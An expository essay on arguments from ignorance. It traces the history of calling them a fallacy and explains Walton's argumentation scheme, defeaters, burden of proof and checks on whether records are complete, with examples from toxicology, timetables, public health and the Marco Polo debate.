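# Arguments from ignorance: when a lack of evidence justifies a conclusion

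## What an argument from ignorance is and why it was called a fallacy

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it, or that it is true because there is no evidence against it. Logic textbooks long listed this as a fallacy, often under the Latin name *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. People still often reason this way. A doctor who finds nothing on a scan tells the patient there is no tumour, and a company whose testers find no dangerous behaviour in an AI system may release it.

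Whether the inference is good depends on the case. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote about arguments from ignorance for more than thirty years, gave two examples that the philosopher of science Elliott Sober has retold. Someone sitting under a tin roof who hears no rain has good reason to think it is not raining, because rain on tin is loud. The same person has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter, but that is no reason to think Jupiter is calm, because they would have no evidence even if a storm were raging there. The inference depends on the expectation premise, usually left unstated, that if the claim were true, someone would have found evidence for it. This premise is true only in the roof example. Walton included it in his scheme for arguments of this kind.

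### The bare form supports opposite conclusions

The negative form of the argument goes from "nobody has shown that p is true" to "p is false". The positive form goes from "nobody has shown that p is false" to "p is true". Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*, a teaching page, takes an example of the negative form from the Soviet news agency Tass, which declared that the abominable snowman does not exist because nobody had found a skull or a single bone. The stock example of the positive form is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

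Judged by its form alone, an argument from ignorance can support any conclusion. Wagemans (2002), in *Conceptualizing fallacies*, starts from a very short medieval proof: nobody has ever proved that God does not exist, so God exists. Anyone can reply that nobody has ever proved that God exists, so God does not exist. The two arguments have the same logical form, so a critic who rejects one for its form must also reject the other.

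The same problem arises outside religion, for example with the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody has proved that it is even, so by the negative form it is odd. Nobody has proved that it is odd either, so by the positive form it is also even. Every unsettled question leads to the same contradiction, and a form of argument that leads from true premises to a contradiction cannot be valid.

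Hardly anyone disputes this. But an argument is valid only when true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and plenty of sensible reasoning offers no guarantee. For example, someone might reason that because the bus has come at ten past eight every weekday this year, it will come at ten past eight tomorrow. As Wagemans points out, twentieth-century critics of formal logic made it clear that calling an argument invalid is different from calling it fallacious. The twin arguments about God show that the bare form is invalid, but they don't settle whether the reasoning is fallacious when the arguer also knows how hard people have looked, and where.

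### From Locke to the textbooks

The term *argumentum ad ignorantiam* originally meant something different from what it means now. John Locke (1690), in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, lists four sorts of argument that people use to win assent, or at least to "awe" their opponents into silence. One appeals to eminent men whom it would seem immodest to contradict, and another presses an opponent with the consequences of the opponent's own principles. In an *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the speaker demands that an opponent either accept what the speaker offers as a proof or produce a better one. Locke thought that only the remaining sort, which draws on "the foundations of knowledge or probability", teaches anybody anything. He reasoned that "I may be ignorant, and not be able to produce a better" proof, but that failure does not make the other person right.

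Ignorance in this sense is comparative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, because Locke's opponent may have evidence, but no better evidence. Locke did not call the move a fallacy. Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826) classed Locke's arguments among those that prove something beside the point, and counted them as fallacies only when someone uses them unfairly. The 1961 edition of Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, an influential textbook, defines the class of such arguments without that qualification and lists *ad ignorantiam* among eighteen informal fallacies.

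*On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) quotes the definition from a later edition, by Copi and Carl Cohen (1990), in which the arguer treats the mere absence of a disproof as enough to make a claim true. Unlike Locke's account, in which one person puts pressure on another, this definition describes a step from premise to conclusion that a person could take alone.

Copi allowed one exception. In a criminal court, where the law presumes the accused innocent, the defence may argue from the prosecution's failure to prove guilt to a verdict of not guilty. The philosopher Gerald Massey objected that this confuses innocence with legal innocence. Many acquitted people did what they were accused of, and if inferring "not so" from "not proved" is fallacious anywhere, it is fallacious in court too. Wreen (2003), in *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*, defends Copi by reading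 his claim narrowly. The defence is asking for a verdict, and the rule that determines the verdict may have no bearing on anything outside the court, just as a rule of Monopoly has none outside the game.

That seems right, but it means courts are much less of an exception. Arguing that the court should acquit is different from arguing that the accused did not do it. On plain matters of fact, such as whether the street lights at some corner were working, Wreen thinks courts judge arguments by basically the same criteria as everyone else, if anything more strictly.

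Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) revived serious work on the subject, called the usual textbook chapter on fallacies "the standard treatment" and described it as "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". His summary of what such chapters taught about arguments from ignorance includes both the ghosts and the courtroom exception.

A year after Hamblin's attack, Richard Robinson (1971) still rejected the argument outright in *Arguing from ignorance*. Its central sentence, quoted by Cummings (2020) in *Arguing from Ignorance*, is "Ignorance is a good ground for suspending judgement, but not for taking a side." Stephen Toulmin and two co-authors wrote in 1984 that treating lack of proof as itself a kind of evidence would trivialise the concept of evidence. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually meant as much the same advice.

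One of Robinson's own examples poses a difficulty for this advice. It is the argument that quintozene, a fungicide, is not harmful to human beings because nobody has ever proved that it is. Wagemans reports that Walton considers this argument reasonable because its conclusion also rests on what scientists have learned from experiments. If nobody had ever tested quintozene, Robinson would be right that we should suspend judgement. But if toxicologists have tested it at length for harm, they are no longer ignorant in the way Robinson's maxim requires, and much of the dispute is about what counts as ignorance.

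The rest of it depends on what counts as knowledge. Cummings thinks that critics such as Robinson hold knowledge to a standard nobody could meet, and borrows the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between certainty beyond reasonable doubt and certainty beyond any possible doubt. In a study of 879 members of the public in Britain, Cummings asked about a food additive that had been used for forty years without apparent harm. One man answered that the long use and the many tests "suggests safety, but doesn't constitute proof of it". Cummings cites this as an example of the same over-strict standard, but it can also be read as an accurate judgement that the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

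### Three things under one name

Hinton traces much of the confusion to writers who use one name for at least three kinds of reasoning. One is a deductive error, the claim that a lack of disproof proves a proposition. No defender of arguments from ignorance accepts that claim, since it would prove that the number of stars is both even and odd.

Another kind is the unfair shift of the burden of proof, in which someone makes a claim and, when asked to support it, challenges the other side to refute it. Lander University illustrates this with a quarrel about sending astronauts to Mars. Johnson calls the idea impractical because the money should go to people in need. Hanson says it is not at all impractical and, when asked why, only challenges Johnson to prove him wrong. Hanson is arguing unfairly whether or not he is right about Mars. Hinton puts Locke's argument in this category, though it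 fits a little loosely, because Locke's arguer has at least offered something as a proof. Hinton also grants that "Have you got a better plan?" can be a fair question when people have to choose what to do.

The term can also mean a defeasible inference, in which someone looks for evidence of a thing, finds none, and concludes that the thing is not there, while remaining ready to withdraw the conclusion. *Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) defends this as a common and legitimate kind of argument that people can also misuse, as in the Salem witchcraft trials. From here on, "argument from ignorance" means this defeasible inference.

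Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who treat fallacies as breaches of the rules for a critical discussion, hold that every *argumentum ad ignorantiam* is a fallacy. They say the arguer takes an opponent's failure to defend a view as proof of the opposite view, and forgets that one can also hold no view at all. But they see no fallacy when a scientist fails to refute a hypothesis and concludes only that nobody has shown it to be false. Wagemans finds that their verdicts on particular cases are more or less the same as Walton's, apart from a minor difference in terminology.

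In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man named Bob is a Soviet spy. Walton allows the investigating commission to conclude, tentatively, that Bob is not a spy. This is a stronger claim than "nobody has shown that Bob is a spy", which would be equally true if the FBI had never investigated him. Walton even wonders whether the commission is arguing from ignorance at all, since a careful investigation has taught it something about Bob. The name "argument from ignorance" describes the good cases poorly, but it is still in use.

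### Conclusions that later evidence can overturn

A defeasible inference supports its conclusion, but the person who drew it may have to withdraw that conclusion on learning more, even if the premises are still true. This cannot happen with a valid deduction. Suppose a visitor rings a neighbour's doorbell three times, hears nobody come, and concludes that the house is empty. This is an ordinary and reasonable argument from ignorance.

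New information that overturns such an inference is called a defeater. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. For example, the visitor might step back and see the neighbour at an upstairs window, which shows that somebody is at home. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the premise and the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. If the visitor instead notices a card by the door that reads "bell broken, please knock", the house may well be empty, but the silence is no longer a reason to think so. In both cases the premise remains true, since nobody came to the door.

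Undercutting defeaters matter a great deal for arguments from ignorance because many of them undermine the expectation premise. The card, for example, undermined the visitor's assumption that someone inside would hear the bell. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the postman mentions that the neighbour mended the bell that morning and forgot to take down the card, the silence is evidence again.

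Two people can disagree about a defeasible conclusion without either being able to settle the matter, so it helps to know which of them has to produce evidence. That side has the burden of proof, and it loses the point if it gives no evidence. In Walton's example, a customer sues a dry cleaner for the value of a dress she says she left there. She has lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because it was up to the customer to show, by a receipt, that she had handed the dress over. She would have committed the fallacy if she had argued that her claim must be accepted because the cleaner could not prove she *hadn't* delivered the dress.

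If the cleaner writes down every garment, the missing entry in the books is evidence that the dress never arrived. But the judge could dismiss the claim even if there were no books, because the customer would still not have met her burden of proof. The judge wouldn't need to form any opinion about where the dress is.

A presumption is a claim that people accept for the time being because nobody has met the burden of showing otherwise. Wreen gives the example of being asked where his brother is and answering that he presumes his brother is at work. He can rely on that presumption until something overturns it, such as a phone call from the golf course. As Wreen reads Walton, a presumption in favour of a claim is the same thing as a burden of proof on its denial.

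Walton treats a presumption as a move in a dialogue that lets the discussion continue when neither side has decisive evidence. Wreen replies that to presume something is just to take it for granted, whether or not there is anyone to argue against, and that a great deal of evidence might support the presumption about his brother. He thinks a person reasoning alone still needs reasons for what they presume, and that having no one object is not such a reason.

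## How to set the argument out, following Walton and his critics

People usually state an argument from ignorance in a few words, such as "nobody has found any, so there aren't any". It is easier to judge once the missing part is on the page. Walton supplied it with an argumentation scheme, which is a template for a common pattern of defeasible inference. On the standard accounts that Godden and Walton (2007) describe, someone who uses a scheme successfully creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion. Hinton quotes the 2008 version of Walton's scheme for arguments from ignorance, which comes to this:

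- Major premise: if A were true, A would be known to be true.
- Minor premise: A is not known to be true.
- Conclusion: A is not true.

The major premise is the expectation premise. In *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (2008), Walton gives the example of historians who have examined tombstones, accounts of military campaigns and other sources, and found no mention of a Roman soldier decorated after his death. Here A is the claim that the Romans gave military decorations posthumously. The minor premise is that historians know of no such award, and the major premise is that they would know of one by now if there had been any. Walton concludes that A is false, but adds that historians must be prepared to give up this conclusion if they find a case.

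An argument for a positive conclusion has the denial of A in place of A. In Hinton's example, students reason that there is no evidence their class is not going ahead, so it is going ahead. They have had no email from the teacher and see no notice on the board. Hinton points out that the negative is only a matter of grammar, because the students are looking for evidence of a cancellation, and cancellations normally leave evidence. The students also know how their teacher announces cancellations. Their argument is therefore a counterexample to Wagemans's claim that all arguments of this kind fail because the expectation premise contains no positive knowledge when the conclusion is positive.

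### Why the "if" allows exceptions

The scheme looks like *modus tollens*, the deductively valid form "if P, then Q; not Q; so not P". If we read it that way, the major premise allows no exceptions. A historian would have to rule out any chance that the Romans made posthumous awards that left no surviving trace, which nobody can do.

Walton therefore reads the "if" more loosely. In a 1999 paper that Hinton quotes, Walton explains that when the first part of such a conditional is true, the second part is normally true too, but with exceptions. The usual illustration is that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion but still believe that birds normally fly. Similarly, a historian who learned that a fire had destroyed one legion's records would have to stop drawing conclusions about that legion, but could still believe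 that the Romans normally recorded such honours.

However, when a rule has exceptions, the absence of the expected result does not always justify concluding that A is false. Suppose a neighbour normally answers the door when she is at home. Nobody answers, so a visitor concludes that she is out. But if the visitor saw her go in a minute ago, she is more likely to be in the bath. The rule and the silence are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how likely she was to be at home before anyone rang. Walton's scheme does not include this likelihood, so anyone who uses it has to consider separately how plausible A was to begin with.

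Walton also worried that the words "if A were true" suggest that A is false, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Hinton thinks this worry is misplaced, because someone can say that a tiger in the room would leave signs without having decided whether there is one. Hinton also shows that the premise can be worded without an "if", as in "One expects tigers in rooms to leave evidence". He considers the argument a *modus tollens*, used presumptively. He and Walton agree that the conclusion is defeasible, so it makes no practical difference which description is right.

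### Closed and sufficiently closed knowledge

How far the argument allows for exceptions depends on how much the arguer already knows. In *Nonfallacious Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1992) distinguished between a closed body of knowledge, which is known to contain every relevant truth, and one that is sufficiently closed for the purpose at hand. The argument is deductive if the body of knowledge is closed and presumptive if it is only sufficiently closed.

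Gariazzo León (2019) retells Walton's example of a traveller who wants to know whether a train to Amsterdam stops at Schiphol. The station timetable does not list Schiphol. If the traveller is right to assume that the timetable lists every stop, then the train does not stop there.

Gariazzo León then changes the story so that the station staff tell the traveller that one stop is missing from the timetable, but not which one. The traveller can now say only that if the train stopped at Schiphol, the timetable would *probably* list it. If the missing stop is equally likely to be any of twenty stations, there is a one in twenty chance that it is Schiphol. It is still reasonable to conclude that the train does not stop there, but a traveller who has a flight to catch might want to check, because a mistake would matter more.

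Walton illustrates a failed argument from ignorance with Aristotle, some of whose works are lost. A scholar cannot conclude that Aristotle never discussed some question in rhetoric just because the surviving works do not discuss it. Walton calls this inference a fallacy because our list of Aristotle's topics is incomplete, and Hinton agrees that an argument from ignorance looks very weak when relevant data are known to be missing.

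That can't be the whole explanation, because the traveller also knows that the timetable is incomplete. The timetable is missing a single stop, and the traveller can estimate the chance that the omission matters. Nobody can make a similar estimate for Aristotle without some idea of how much he wrote about rhetoric in the lost works.

In his 1995 book, Walton also divides arguments from ignorance into epistemic, inductive and dialectical types, a division that goes back to his work with the logician John Woods. In the epistemic type, the arguer consults a body of knowledge that is more or less complete, as the traveller does. In the inductive type, the arguer relies on searches or tests that found nothing. The dialectical type depends on which side of a discussion has the burden of proof.

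Hinton finds Walton's account of the three types far from clear. He takes the main difference between the epistemic and inductive types to be the nature of the evidence and whether it could ever be complete. For example, a railway can list every stop a train makes, but no company can test a drug on everybody who will ever take it. Walton's basic scheme covers both types, but it fits the dialectical type badly because a debater who says "prove me wrong" need not believe that anyone would have found a proof if one existed.

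### Questions for testing the argument

Each of Walton's schemes comes with critical questions that a doubter can put to the arguer. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno give three for the argument from ignorance: how far the search for evidence has gone, which side has the burden of proof, and how strong a proof that side needs to meet it. In *Argument from Ignorance and Argument from Silence*, Lisanyuk and Khamidov (2021) report a version of Walton's scheme with two questions: how complete the search is, and how complete the knowledge must be to support the conclusion adequately.

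The question about the search tests the expectation premise. A historian who has read fifty Roman tombstones and one who has read five thousand may both know of no posthumous decoration, but the second is much more likely to have come across one if the Romans awarded them. The questions about burden and strength of proof concern the setting, since evidence that satisfies a historian might not satisfy a court.

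Asking a critical question does not always defeat the argument. Walton notes that the critic sometimes has to back the question with evidence. "You may have missed a tombstone" is a weak objection because it is always true, but pointing to a military cemetery that nobody has excavated would be a serious objection.

### Hinton's version: evidence instead of knowledge

Hinton objects to the phrase "known to be true" because it leaves open who would know and why. In an argument about God, a believer could reject the minor premise by saying "I just know", and the discussion would be stuck. Hinton's own scheme refers to evidence that both sides can examine:

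- There is no reliable evidence of p available to us.
- If p were true, we could reasonably expect to have such evidence.
- So p is not true.

The arguer therefore has to show that the evidence really is unavailable and that it is reasonable to expect such evidence. Hinton claims only that the scheme shows the two sides what they should be arguing about, not that it can decide a case.

Lisanyuk and Khamidov split the question of what evidence to expect into whether p would produce any and whether it would reach us. They imagine someone arguing that Ivan, an adult neighbour, did not have chickenpox last week, because people would have noticed. Chickenpox very probably gives an adult a visible rash, but the argument still fails if the speaker did not see Ivan that week, met him only in the dark, or does not know what chickenpox looks like.

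The split also helps in judging warning systems. Lisanyuk and Khamidov describe how the St Petersburg water company monitors its treated wastewater with live crayfish that have heart sensors attached to their shells. If the hearts of all six crayfish suddenly beat one and a half to two times as fast, a red light comes on in the control room. When the light stays off, the staff infer that the water is clean. They could be wrong because a pollutant does not affect crayfish or because the sensors have failed, and an engineer would deal with these two problems differently.

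Hinton's change of wording can also change the conclusion. Suppose the investigators looking into Bob, the suspected Soviet spy, find one unexplained payment from a Soviet official. They still do not *know* that Bob is a spy, so Walton's minor premise is true. If they are confident that they would know if he were, they could use Walton's scheme to clear him. They could not use Hinton's scheme, at least until they had explained the payment, because they have some evidence against him.

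Hinton's first premise would hardly ever be true, though, if we read it too strictly. Gariazzo León points out that most claims have at least a little evidence in their favour. If all we know about a man is that he lives in a Spanish-speaking country, that is slight evidence that his name is Gervasio, since he is more likely to be called Gervasio than Trevor. It is still reasonable to believe that his name is *not* Gervasio. So it is best to write down the particular evidence we would expect if p were true, and then check whether it is missing.

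### Supplying the missing premise: quintozene

We start setting out Robinson's argument about the fungicide quintozene with the claim that lacks evidence, that quintozene harms people. The stated premise is that toxicologists have no reliable evidence that it does. We have to supply the premise that if quintozene harmed people, the toxicologists' experiments would have given them reliable evidence of it. The conclusion that quintozene does not harm people follows defeasibly from these two premises.

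The missing premise has to deal with the possibility that quintozene harms people without anybody having evidence of it. The premise "if there is evidence that quintozene is harmful, then it is harmful" does not do this. Hinton warns against supplying it because it makes the argument an instance of denying the antecedent, a formal fallacy.

The next step is to ask what supports the expectation premise, which for quintozene depends on what the experiments could have detected. If they had lasted two years, for example, they could not have revealed a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. The toxicologists could then conclude only that quintozene causes no harm within two years, not that it is harmless. Writing out the expectation premise often shows that the conclusion needs to be narrowed.

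Setting an argument out this way can also show that it has no support. CAUL OER Collective's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a teaching text, gives the example of a manufacturer whose pesticide, NoMoreBugs, may harm people who use it on their tomatoes. The manufacturer tells a critic that the product is safe, that the critic has no evidence otherwise, and that the company will keep selling it. We can supply the same kind of premise here, that if NoMoreBugs were harmful, the critic would have evidence. But we have no reason to believe this of a critic who has never tested the product.

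### Is it really an inference to the best explanation?

Kreider (2006), in *Informal Fallacies As Inferences To The Best Explanation*, objects to supplying premises like this for two reasons. Doing so assumes too much about what the speaker had in mind, and it can be done for every argument from ignorance, however bad. For example, if a student says that God does not exist because there is no evidence, we could add the premise that we would have found evidence by now if God existed. If we always did this, no argument from ignorance would contain an error of reasoning, and the bad ones would only have doubtful premises.

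Kreider instead treats these arguments as inferences to the best explanation. If there is no evidence of a tiger in the room, the best explanation is that there is no tiger, and we can ignore the possibility of an invisible, silent one. The student reasons badly because another good explanation for the lack of evidence is that the student has considered few, if any, of the arguments for God's existence.

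Hinton answers a later version of the paper, *Informal Fallacies as Abductive Inferences* (2016). He argues that the absence of a tiger is the best explanation only because a tiger would have left signs, which is the expectation premise again. He suspects that most speakers would supply the premise if asked. In any case, the aim is to find out when the argument is justified, and that does not require knowing what the speaker was thinking. The answer then depends on whether the premises are reasonable, which Hinton does not see as a problem because judging that is what informal logicians do.

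Hinton seems right about the tiger, and the two approaches usually lead to the same verdict. Both writers discuss the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, where 1,200 inspectors found little of interest in fifteen months. Kreider mentions a rival explanation, that someone had smuggled the weapons to Syria or another neighbouring country. Anyone who believes this also denies the expectation premise, because inspectors in Iraq would not have found weapons in Syria.

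The approaches can differ when A was very probable from the start, as when the visitor saw the neighbour going in. Someone comparing explanations would naturally consider this, whereas someone filling in the scheme might forget it. But Kreider admits that philosophers have not agreed on what makes one explanation better than another, so his approach gives less guidance than the scheme about what to check.

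### Disputes about the name

Several of the other objections are about which arguments count as arguments from ignorance. Hinton, for example, imagines having a complete list of football World Cup winners. Poland is not on it, so Poland has never won. He denies that this is an argument from ignorance, because the arguer is not ignorant of anything relevant.

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn do include such cases, because they have the same underlying form. They add that the closed-world assumption, that a body of records contains every relevant fact about its subject, is rarely justified in real life. Hinton thinks it is justified all the time, for example when he assumes that an attendance list names everyone who came to his class.

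Nobody in this dispute doubts that Poland has never won the World Cup, so they disagree only about what to call that argument. The name may matter more for the attendance list, because a teacher who thinks of the inference as a deduction may not consider that a student could have arrived late and forgotten to sign. Whatever we call it, the argument is only as secure as the belief that the list is complete.

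Copi and Cohen object that the good cases rest on knowledge, or at least a conviction, that the evidence would have appeared, rather than on ignorance. Walton replies that this defines the term too strictly, and that textbooks usually count such cases as arguments from ignorance. Hinton goes further and calls the objection incoherent. By Copi and Cohen's own definition, the arguer has to know that nobody has proved the claim false, so even their fallacious cases rest partly on knowledge.

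Gariazzo León sees the opposite problem with Walton's broader definition. Someone who has seen many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black also relies on not knowing of any raven of another colour. If a mixture of knowledge and ignorance is enough, every good defeasible argument is an argument from ignorance. As Gariazzo León reads him, Walton picks out his examples by how people word them, stating what they do not know and leaving out what they do. Copi and Walton could both accept that a careful investigation supports the conclusion that Bob is not a spy. Gariazzo León grants that the objection about classification may be fairly superficial.

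Van Eemeren and Grootendorst use the name "argument from ignorance" only for fallacies, and they call the mistake "absolutizing the failure of a defence". Under their rules, a person who fails to defend a view must withdraw it, but a critic who then asserts the opposite view takes on a burden of proof. The fallacious arguer ignores that burden, as the manufacturer of NoMoreBugs does. The toxicologists don't ignore it, because they offer their experiments as evidence.

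Van Eemeren and Grootendorst may sometimes disagree with Walton about more than terminology. They let a scientist who fails to refute a hypothesis conclude only that nobody has refuted it, whereas Walton allows the conclusion that quintozene is not harmful. If they would also accept that conclusion once the toxicologists had supported the expectation premise, the dispute is only about what to call the argument. Otherwise, they and Walton would give different answers to a farmer who asks whether quintozene is safe.

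### Disputes that can change the verdict

Wagemans's main criticism is that Walton uses two different criteria for a reasonable argument from ignorance. The first, positive knowledge, is met if we can add the premise that evidence would have been found. The second, bad consequences, depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, as when Walton advises treating a gun as loaded if we don't know that it is unloaded. Walton does not explain which criterion takes priority, or whose losses count.

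The choice matters for Senator Joseph McCarthy's hearings in the 1950s, where some people were accused of being Communists because nothing in the files disproved it. Walton rejects this argument because there was no real evidence and because the accusation had serious consequences for the accused. Wagemans notes that Walton does not consider the consequences of having Communists in the country. Someone who feared those consequences more than the harm to the accused could use the same criterion to defend the accusers.

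Hinton and Gariazzo León both avoid this problem by separating what we should believe from what we should do. The danger of a mistake can be a good reason to take precautions, but it is not evidence that what we fear is true. In the hearings, fear of Communist infiltration might have justified checking someone's background before giving them secret work, but it could not have made that person any more likely to be a Communist.

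Hinton partly defends Walton on the grounds that he designed his schemes mainly for practical reasoning, where the aim is to choose a prudent course of action. It then matters less whether the conclusion is a belief or a policy. But Walton also applies the scheme to the question of whether Aristotle discussed a topic in rhetoric, which involves no choice of action. For questions of fact, then, only the criterion of positive knowledge is relevant.

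A last dispute is whether a good argument from ignorance always needs an expectation premise. Bertrand Russell imagined a teapot in orbit between Earth and Mars, too small for any instrument to detect. We would have no evidence of it even if it were there, so Walton's scheme gives us no reason to deny that it exists. Yet almost everyone would deny it without hesitation. Gariazzo León considers whether people are following a rule of economy, under which they reject anything for which there is no evidence at all. An argument that used this rule would rest on ignorance alone, and would meet even Copi's strict definition.

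Gariazzo León doubts that the teapot supports such a rule. We know that people make teapots and that no people live in that part of space, which is ordinary evidence that no teapot is there. To test the rule, we would need an example of something we have no such knowledge about, and it is much less obvious that we should deny that such a thing exists. This seems right, and it fits Walton's point about the storm on Jupiter.

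*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* also presents arguments as cogent even though the principle "if p were true, then p would be known to be true" need not hold for them. The teapot example is at least a reason not to reject a conclusion as soon as the expectation premise fails. When that premise fails, the empty search no longer counts against the claim, but we may have other reasons to think the claim false.

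## How to check that the records are complete and have been searched

A conclusion drawn from finding nothing in a set of records may be wrong, either because the records lack the relevant entry or because the searcher missed it. Cummings therefore sets two conditions for a good argument from ignorance. The records must be complete (the closed-world assumption), and someone must have searched them as fully as possible, by every reasonable means (the extensive search criterion).

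Cummings illustrates both conditions with a timetable, much as Walton did with the train to Amsterdam. Her timetable shows a train from Belfast to Dublin stopping at Dundalk and Drogheda. A friend asks whether the train stops at Newry, and Cummings answers that it does not. Her answer depends on the timetable listing every stop and on her having read the whole entry for that train.

Suppose the friend notices that the timetable is two years old, or that a page has fallen out. The railway may have added a stop at Newry since it printed the timetable, or the missing page may list one. Both discoveries are undercutting defeaters, because they weaken the case that the train doesn't stop at Newry without showing that it does. If Cummings had instead read the Sunday column by mistake, the timetable would be complete and her search would be at fault. A second look would correct that mistake, but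 rereading an old timetable wouldn't reveal a stop that the railway added last month.

An old timetable may be a complete record of the trains that ran two years ago but not of those running now, so it helps to put a date on the conclusion. Health agencies often do this with phrases such as "to date" or "at this stage". Cummings values these phrases because they remind readers that later evidence may overturn the claim.

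### A checklist for "no evidence" claims

Most people who read that there is "no evidence" of some harm cannot inspect the records themselves. Cummings suggests looking for signs that the records are complete and that someone competent has searched them. Put as questions, her signs are:

- Have enough people come into contact with the thing for any harm to show?
- Has enough time passed for the harm to appear?
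- How many cases did the investigators examine?
- Do the investigators have the right expertise for this question?
- Did they review all the evidence, or only part of it?

Cummings imagines an investigation into whether restaurant workers in New York carry hepatitis A. If public health experts test 10,000 workers and find no carriers, we can be fairly confident that there are none, or at least very few. If budget cuts have left nobody to take blood samples, the lack of known carriers is not evidence that there are none. If the department tests all 10,000 workers but its reviewers read only the 2,500 results from the north of the city, it has adequate records but hasn't searched them adequately. The remaining results would have to be read by people with the relevant expertise, not by astrophysicists, for example. The number of cases that must be checked depends on how rare the condition is,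 and can be calculated.

Long and widespread use of a pesticide is evidence that it does not make people ill only if someone has compared people who were exposed to it with people who were not. Cummings thinks we can be reasonably certain that a pesticide does not make people ill if it has been used extensively for fifty years and there is no evidence that it has. But if it caused a few extra cases of a common cancer each year, doctors could treat every one of those patients without suspecting the pesticide.

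Cummings's example of water fluoridation is stronger for this reason. In 2014 Public Health England, a government agency, reported no evidence that fluoridation schemes harmed health. About six million people lived in areas with such schemes, many of which had run for over forty years. The agency compared those areas with others and found no difference in rates of hip fracture, cancer, Down's syndrome births or deaths from all causes. But the ordinary reader Cummings imagines has little more than the agency's reputation as evidence that the search was thorough. A description of what the agency searched would be better evidence.

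In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question and assess its quality, but even this search can't show that a treatment doesn't work if nobody has tested it. Cummings cites a review that found "no evidence from randomised trials" that speech therapy helps children with early acquired dysarthria, a disorder that affects the control of speech. She considers this strong support for the conclusion that the therapy does not work, but the quoted words would also be true if nobody had ever run such a trial. Before drawing her conclusion, a reader needs to know how many trials the reviewers found and how many children took part.

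Investigators can also search competently for the wrong thing. In December 2011 the French government recommended removing breast implants made by the company Poly Implant Prothèse. On the same day Sally Davies, the chief medical officer in London, said that there was no evidence of a link to cancer or of an increased risk of rupture. She cited toxicity tests on the silicone filler and a review of cancers in women with implants. These were relevant to cancer, but, as Cummings points out, toxicity tests could not show how often the implants rupture. Six months later an expert group reported that the company's implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants. So another useful question for the list is whether the search could have found this kind of evidence.

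### How records fall short

Few records pass every check, and how they are incomplete matters. Hinton distinguishes records with known gaps, records that may have gaps, and records that nobody could ever complete.

To illustrate a known gap, he returns to his list of World Cup winners and leaves the winner blank for one year. He thinks Poland's absence from the list would then be unlikely to convince us, even provisionally, that it has never won. That seems too strict, because we can often investigate a gap once we know where it is. Poland did not enter in 1950, so a blank for that year would not matter, but a blank for 1974, when Poland had one of its best teams, would be a good reason to check elsewhere before concluding anything.

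Hinton finds it harder to judge records that *may* have gaps, because we do not know how much is missing. In practice, he writes, people either treat such records as complete or accept that an argument from ignorance is the best they can do. They can sometimes do a little better by testing the records against cases they already know. A teacher who remembers seeing five students in class can check whether all five signed the attendance list. If one name is missing, the teacher should hesitate to mark other students absent just because they didn't sign.

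Drug testing can never produce a complete record, so, as Hinton notes, each jurisdiction has to set a minimum level of testing. A drug that passes can be safe enough for general use, but nobody can say it is perfectly safe.

A database designer can adopt the closed-world assumption, a rule that treats a statement as false if it can't be proved from the database. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set it out formally in 1978. An airline's database, for example, lists only the flights that exist. If a customer searches for a direct flight from Cork to Lima, the program finds none and reports that none exists. Without the rule, it could report only that the answer is unknown. The rule fails when the database contains an "either/or" fact. Suppose it records that a train stops at either Newry or Portadown, but not which. The program can't prove that the train stops at Newry, so it treats that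 as false. It does the same for Portadown, and together the two results contradict the recorded fact.

### When a historical source is silent

Historians often argue from silence, concluding that an event did not happen because a source that should have mentioned it does not. Lisanyuk and Khamidov distinguish this from other arguments from ignorance by who had to make the effort. In an argument from silence, the source must have supplied full information, whereas in other cases the person reasoning must usually have searched properly.

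Some cases fit both descriptions. Under Russian law, a court may declare a person dead after five years without news of them at their home. Lisanyuk and Khamidov point out that relatives or the authorities will have searched during that time, and that a living person would have been in touch.

Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, French historians who wrote a handbook on historical method in 1898, allowed the argument from silence in only two situations. In one, a document's author meant to record every fact of a certain kind and knew them all, as an official listing the provinces of the Roman Empire might. In the other, the fact was so important that the author could not have described the subject without it. A historian also has to ask whether the whole document has survived, because a fact missing from the surviving text may have been recorded in a part that was lost.

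These conditions help with the dispute over whether Marco Polo reached China. The Venetian merchant's book describes some seventeen years there in the late thirteenth century. Frances Wood, who looked after the Chinese collections at the British Library, argued in *Did Marco Polo Go to China?* (1995) that he probably never got there. Part of her case was that the book does not mention the Great Wall, tea or foot-binding.

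Marco Polo's silence about the Great Wall is weak evidence that he never went to China. Most of the wall that tourists visit today dates from the Ming dynasty, which came to power in 1368, more than seventy years after Polo left. Older earth walls existed, but many were in poor repair, and a traveller could easily have thought them not worth describing. His silence about tea is harder to explain, because many people in the cities he describes drank it. Still, he was not trying to list everything the Chinese drank, and his book survives only in copies that differ from one another, so a passage about tea could have been lost.

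Polo's absence from the records of Yangzhou is stronger evidence. Some versions of the book say he governed the city for three years, but Chinese local histories that list the officials who served there do not include him. The compilers of such lists tried to name every senior official, so this is close to the first situation that Langlois and Seignobos allowed. It is a good reason to doubt that Polo governed Yangzhou, but a much weaker reason to doubt that he went to China, since nobody kept a list of visiting merchants.

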